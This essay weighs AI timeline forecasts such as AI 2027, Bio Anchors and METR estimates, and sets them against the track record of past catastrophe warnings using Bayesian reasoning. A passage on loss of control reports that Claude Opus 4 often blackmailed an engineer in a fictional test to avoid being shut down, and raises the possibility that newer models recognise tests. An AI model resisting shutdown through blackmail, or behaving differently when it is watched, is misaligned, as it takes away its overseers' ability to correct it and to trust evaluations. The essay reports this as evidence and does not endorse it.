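After *AI 2027* was published, the forecasts behind it shifted toward slower progress during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean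 that AI is multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level that AI reaches five months later in the scenario.

That is a large revision to base on an uncertain figure. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and its 80% figure for AI's share was a guess. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times and AI's share were still 80%, AI would be multiplying the speed by only about 1.2.

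Others changed their forecasts because of AI's results in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls thinking earlier that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This change is a useful sign of how far the results exceeded expectations, but it isn't independent support for other forecasts of short timelines, because many forecasters were reacting to the same few months of news.

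Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had previously argued for timelines of several decades, so 2040 is fairly early by that standard.

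Forecasts on forecasting sites have also tended to be later than those of AI companies' leaders. According to the scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Metaculus's February 2026 forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Kurzweil's long-standing date of 2029 is therefore earlier than the typical forecast there, but no longer eccentric.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made one of the forecasts that can be checked soonest. In November 2026, Digg reported, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65%. By this Legg means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. The forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. Legg and Erdil could both be right, because an AI that can do ordinary mental tasks in 2027 might still be many years from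 automating every job.

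## Combining the record with other evidence about AI risk

Karnofsky argues that a mediocre forecasting record is enough to support his case, and he doesn't claim that the three novelists did better. Forecasts of transformative AI might deserve as much trust as Asimov's difficult predictions, about half of which came true, or as little as Heinlein's, which Karnofsky calls "basically crap". He thinks someone who can't tell which comparison is better still has reason to take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century for humanity.

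Arb scored 48% of Asimov's difficult predictions as correct and 6% of Heinlein's, leaving out the ambiguous ones. A reader who finds the two comparisons equally apt can average them:

0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 6% = 27%

A 27% chance of a change as large as the industrial revolution would justify a great deal of preparation, and even a 6% chance would justify some. Karnofsky expects today's forecasts to be more accurate than the novelists' guesses because people put more work into the forecasts, but his argument doesn't depend on their being more accurate.

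This argument assumes that the novelists' predictions were about as hard as the prediction that AI will be transformative. The difficult predictions Asimov got right include telephone screens that display documents, which changed the world less than the industrial revolution did. If predictions of changes that large come true only 1% of the time, the main reason to prepare for transformative AI is how much is at stake.

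High stakes can justify acting on a low probability, but only if the action helps. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney separates predicting the future from predicting how an action will change it. It is easy to predict that the universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but no one can affect whether it does. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that transformative AI is coming but be wrong about which research or laws would make it safer.

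Whether the stakes justify an effort depends on how much it reduces the risk. By Tarsney's estimate, $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives. He considers a range of figures for how much the same sum could reduce the risk of human extinction, from a deliberately pessimistic 2 in 100 trillion to 1 in 10 million. At the higher figure, the money would save an average of 800 of the 8 billion people alive today, so it would do more good than the vitamins even if only those people count. At the lower figure, it would save far less than one of them on average, and could do more good than the vitamins only if enormous numbers of future people count too.

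### Bio Anchors and the guess inside it

Karnofsky also considers stated probabilities a strength of today's forecasts. Luu replies that they help only if they come from understanding the subject, and that the most important number in Karnofsky's main example is a guess.

The example is Bio Anchors, a model of when transformative AI will arrive that Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It works in four steps:

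1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using several comparisons with biology. One starts from the human brain, another from all the animal brains in evolutionary history.
2. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford, given their spending and the falling price of computing.
3. Allow for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation.
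4. Find when the available computation reaches the required amount.

In Karnofsky's summary, the model gives transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Luu points out that the last figure depends on how far the cost of computing is assumed to fall after 2025. It is 34% if computers get no cheaper and 88% if computation becomes free and unlimited. Cotra assumed roughly a millionfold improvement, and Luu objects that she had no deep expertise in semiconductors and little evidence for that assumption. Luu thinks someone who simply guessed 80% would at least be open about guessing, whereas the model makes the same guess look like a result.

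This is a good objection to treating 80% as a precise estimate. An evaluator can partly meet it by giving the uncertain input a range of values. Suppose there is a 30% chance that computing hardly gets cheaper, a 50% chance that it improves as much as Cotra assumed, and a 20% chance that it improves enormously more. The overall probability is then

0.3 × 34% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.2 × 88% ≈ 68%

The objection is weaker against the claim that people should take transformative AI seriously. Even if computers get no cheaper, the model puts the chance of transformative AI at 34%. But Luu thinks that figure is too high, and that the model's 88% for a world with free computation is too low. If Luu is right, the model has problems that a better forecast of computing costs wouldn't fix.

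### What happened to the model's dates

Cotra's original median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By February 2026, when the blog Astral Codex Ten published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The review traces the error mainly to algorithms. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI's later data put the figure at 3.0. She had relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time to about 32 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.3 times a year, partly because researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability.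 Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close. With everything included, she expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. The model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹², starting in 2020. At a constant growth factor *g*, that takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years:

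| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 |

These dates are earlier than Cotra's median partly because the calculation assumes that growth never slows. John Crox did the correction properly in 2025, using Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors, and got 2030.

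Luu was therefore right that a poorly supported input could decide the answer, but picked the wrong input. The guess about computing costs has held up well so far. The model's actual mistake made its forecast too late, whereas people who heard that the model rested on guesses may have concluded that AI was further away than the forecast suggested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a better warning. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

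The corrected date of 2030 isn't a success yet. It matches many current forecasts, but the people who made them had seen the same data. The wider method of comparing computers with brains also has a short record. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg used it around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. Of these dates, only Moravec's 2010 has passed, and it was wrong.

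### Working out a combined probability

An evaluator can combine the old record with newer evidence in three steps:

1. Choose the reference class, preferably before looking up its hit rate.
2. Take its hit rate as the prior.
3. Multiply by the likelihood ratio of the evidence that the prior doesn't already reflect.

Two hit rates from earlier evaluations make useful priors, because they are far apart. Luu found 7% of Kurzweil's predictions correct, and Albright's panel judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000* accurate. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the calculations are

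(7 : 93) × 5 = 35 : 93, or 27%

(45 : 55) × 5 = 225 : 55, or 80%

Stronger evidence brings the two results closer together:

| Prior | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 27% | 79% |
| 45% | 80% | 98% |

With a ratio of 5, the choice of reference class still determines whether the claim is unlikely or very likely. With a ratio of 50, both readers should expect the claim to come true, but the chance that it won't is 21% for one and about 2% for the other. That difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on plans that work only if the claim is true.

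Most mistakes happen in the third step, because the choice of reference class may already reflect the evidence. About 80% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000* on computers and communication came true. An evaluator might use that figure as the prior for AI, reasoning that AI also benefits from steady trends in computing. Moving from 45% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4.9. If the evaluator then multiplies the odds by 5 for the trend in computing, the probability rises to 95%, but the evaluator has counted the trend twice.

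Several weak pieces of evidence that share a source, such as stories that borrow from one another, aren't independent, so an evaluator shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were. Luu complains that Karnofsky supports his view with a long list of sources of very uneven quality. If several of those sources reflect the opinions of the same people, they aren't independent either.

It helps to write down both probabilities before dividing them to get a ratio. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Someone might think such a result had a 50% chance of appearing by now if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 5. A critic could dispute the 10%, perhaps because computers can check their own answers in mathematics but not in most other work. If the critic's figure is 30%, the ratio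 falls to 1.7, which raises a prior of 7% to only 11%.

### When direct evidence replaces the record

The record of past predictions hardly matters once people can observe the thing being predicted. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, METR's tests in early 2026 already showed models completing software tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. People can use those results to judge whether models will soon handle day-long tasks, without knowing how Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 turned out. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises a prior of 7% to 99% and one of 45% to 99.9%.

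Evidence this strong exists for what AI systems can do and, to a lesser extent, for how fast they are improving. The evidence is weaker for transformative AI, which would have to change the economy, not only pass tests. A sceptic can accept every benchmark result and still expect regulation, cost or a lack of demand to slow AI's effects.

The evidence about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system, is harder to interpret. In tests, Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but the scenario was fictional, and Anthropic's later models stopped doing it. The original behaviour could be an early sign of a lasting problem or a fault that developers can train away. Its disappearance could mean that training worked or that newer models recognise the test. Each result is fairly likely whether or not loss of control is a serious risk,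 so its likelihood ratio is probably nearer to 2 than to 50.

Extinction adds another step, and no experiment can observe it in advance. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that people lose control if transformative AI arrives, and a 25% chance that losing control leads to extinction. If the probability of transformative AI is 27%, the risk of extinction by this route is

0.27 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 1.4%

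If new test results raise the first number to 98%, the risk becomes 4.9%. That is a large increase, but most of the disagreement between people who fear extinction and people who don't is about the other two numbers. Better test scores affect those only indirectly, for example as evidence that AI is improving faster than methods for controlling it.

Direct evidence is weaker for these claims, so the prior matters more. Past warnings of catastrophe are a closer match to them than predictions about telephones and Mars, whose hit rate makes a poor prior.

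### Counting past warnings

Luu took a quick, informal look at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who scored Kurzweil) went further and built a reference class to forecast how the alarm about climate change would turn out. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, they collected 71 proposed comparisons and kept 26 that met three conditions:

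- The warning forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment.
- Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- People called for strong action.

By their count, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. The list includes the famine warnings of the 1960s and the global cooling warnings of the 1970s, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2013).

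With no successes in 26 cases, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used gives an estimated success rate of 0.5/27, or about 2%. This estimate is quite uncertain, since a true rate of 11% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

There are good reasons to distrust the zero itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but thought its execution "disturbingly flawed". *Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011) explains that the researchers had already concluded that the climate alarm came from "an anti-scientific political movement" when they turned to historical comparisons. They did ask experts with different views to suggest cases, but someone who has already reached a conclusion shouldn't also decide which cases qualify and whether each warning was right.

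Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reached almost the opposite result. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. The four were the 1976 US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third.

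The 88-case study's definition of a false alarm excludes warnings that governments ignored, so the mistaken warning linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism doesn't count. This makes sense for a study of excessive regulation, but it leaves out false alarms that matter to anyone asking how often warnings are right. Cox (2007) also objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

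We can't tell how often warnings come true from either 0 out of 26 or 4 out of 88. Green and Armstrong started with cases that people considered similar to an alarm they already rejected, and Hansen and Tickner started with cases from critics of regulation. A fair sample would include every warning that met a written rule.

### Four famous warnings

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is the clearest failure. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". It also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, which fell instead. This wording rules out the defense that farmers and governments acted in time. Ehrlich later denied having made predictions.

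*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to score. Donella Meadows and colleagues used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to produce several scenarios. In the standard scenario, growth continues into the twenty-first century and then gives way to decline. The book also calculated how long known reserves of resources such as metals and oil would last, and repeated the calculation with five times as much of each. Many people nonetheless remember it as a failed prediction that metals and oil would run out before 2000.

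Later checks have been more favorable to the book. In 2008 Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard scenario better than the two alternatives he tested. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the closest match with two other scenarios, one ending in collapse and one in a milder decline. But these scenarios hardly diverge before about 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence about which ending is more likely. The book's central warning can't yet be counted as a hit or a miss.

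In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The warning was right about the cause and the damage, and people prevented the worst consequences by acting on it. They could perhaps have acted sooner. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* uses CFCs and other cases to examine whether earlier action would have cost society less.

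The year 2000 computer bug is an ambiguous case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Some faults slipped through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Critics point out that countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few problems, but those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for everyone. The flaw was real, but nobody knows how bad the results would have been without the repairs.

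### Why correct warnings are easy to miss

When people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks false afterwards. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings would come true unless somebody acted, and people prevent 15 of those disasters. Counting only the disasters that happened would suggest that 5% of the warnings were right, although 20% deserved attention. This could greatly affect Green and Armstrong's list, because 25 of its alarms included calls for government action and governments imposed regulations in 23 of those cases.

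Regulation doesn't prove that a warning was right, since anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that it was prevented. An evaluator needs evidence other than the final outcome to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm. For ozone, there were laboratory results, measurements of the gases in the air and an observed hole in the ozone layer. For the Year 2000 computer bug, engineers could set a clock forward and see what failed. An evaluator can also look at places that ignored the warning, or check whether whoever gave the warning said beforehand what would happen if people acted.

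Memory also makes the record look worse, because a failed prophecy of doom makes a better story than a disaster that somebody prevented. The European Environment Agency notes a similar imbalance in costs, because the costs of prevention are usually immediate and clear, while the costs of inaction come later and are harder to assign. Writers also copy lists of false alarms from one another. Hansen and Tickner found that a few publications had supplied most of their 88 cases, and that some companies had deliberately promoted claims of excessive regulation. But selection can favour the pessimists too, as in the agency's own case studies, which began with harms that had already happened.

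Predictions of human extinction are also subject to observer selection, because nobody is left to record one that comes true. Imagine 1,000 planets, each of which receives one warning of extinction. If the warnings are right 10% of the time, 900 planets survive, and if they are right half the time, 500 do. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets all report that no such warning has ever come true. Surviving historians would therefore find a success rate of zero whatever the risk had been.

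Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence that the risk of extinction was low. Some hold that it is not, because we could not have observed anything else. Others reply that it is some evidence, because survival was more likely if the risk was low. In the example, survival was 90% likely if the risk was low and 50% likely if it was high, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. On either view, a long list of failed extinction predictions is much weaker evidence than a list of failed predictions about flying cars.

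Observer selection doesn't explain why other warnings failed. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it. Scientists can also study some extinction risks using evidence from places without observers, for example by counting craters on the Moon to estimate how often large asteroids strike.

### The sceptics' case and the reply

The sceptics' best argument from this record is that past warnings had expert support too. Experts, politicians and the media backed all 26 alarms on Green and Armstrong's list. If so many of those alarms were wrong, worry among AI researchers adds little, because an alarm needed expert backing to be listed at all. An evaluator who starts from that 2% and then multiplies by 5 for surveys of researchers counts expert worry twice.

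False alarms also do harm. Hansen and Tickner report that the response to swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths and diverted resources from other serious health risks. In his book, Ehrlich called for "determined and successful efforts at population control" in response to a predicted famine that did not happen.

Someone worried about AI can reply by rejecting the zero, for the reasons above, or by accepting the 2% and adding evidence that the earlier alarms lacked. Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism that others could test. The comparable evidence for AI is how systems behave in experiments and in use, and whether they misbehave less or more as they become more capable. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises a prior of 2% to about 9%.

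Even a low probability can justify precautions. If a warning has a 2% chance of being right and a precaution would prevent half of such disasters, the precaution is worth taking when the disaster would do more than 100 times as much harm as the precaution (1 / (0.02 × 0.5)). The precaution would be unnecessary 49 times out of 50, but the calculation already accounts for that. For human extinction, measures that do little harm, such as testing models before release, easily meet this threshold. A long halt to all AI development would sacrifice far more, including any cures for diseases that AI would have helped to find, so whether it is justified depends much more on the exact probabilities.

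The record of warnings is therefore a good reason for sceptics to ask for a mechanism and evidence specific to AI, but not to ignore that evidence once someone provides it.

### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using a hit rate without its denominator | The writer says that "futurists are right half the time" but doesn't say which futurists, predictions or dates |
| Choosing the class to fit the conclusion | Every case on the list points the same way, and obvious exceptions such as ozone are missing or have odd verdicts |
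| Counting evidence twice | The writer picks computing as the class because of its steady trends, then cites the same trends as new evidence |
| Trusting a model more than its inputs | A single probability appears without a range, and changing one guessed input moves it by tens of percentage points |
| Treating uncertainty as reassurance | The writer calls a forecast unreliable, then plans as if the event were certain to come late or never |
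| Moving from ability to harm | The case for extinction cites test scores but gives no separate reasons why people would lose control or fail to recover it |
| Scoring open or prevented disasters as false | The list gives no due dates and doesn't mention what people did in response |
| Letting the stakes replace the probability | The recommendation would be the same at 20%, 1% or one in a billion |
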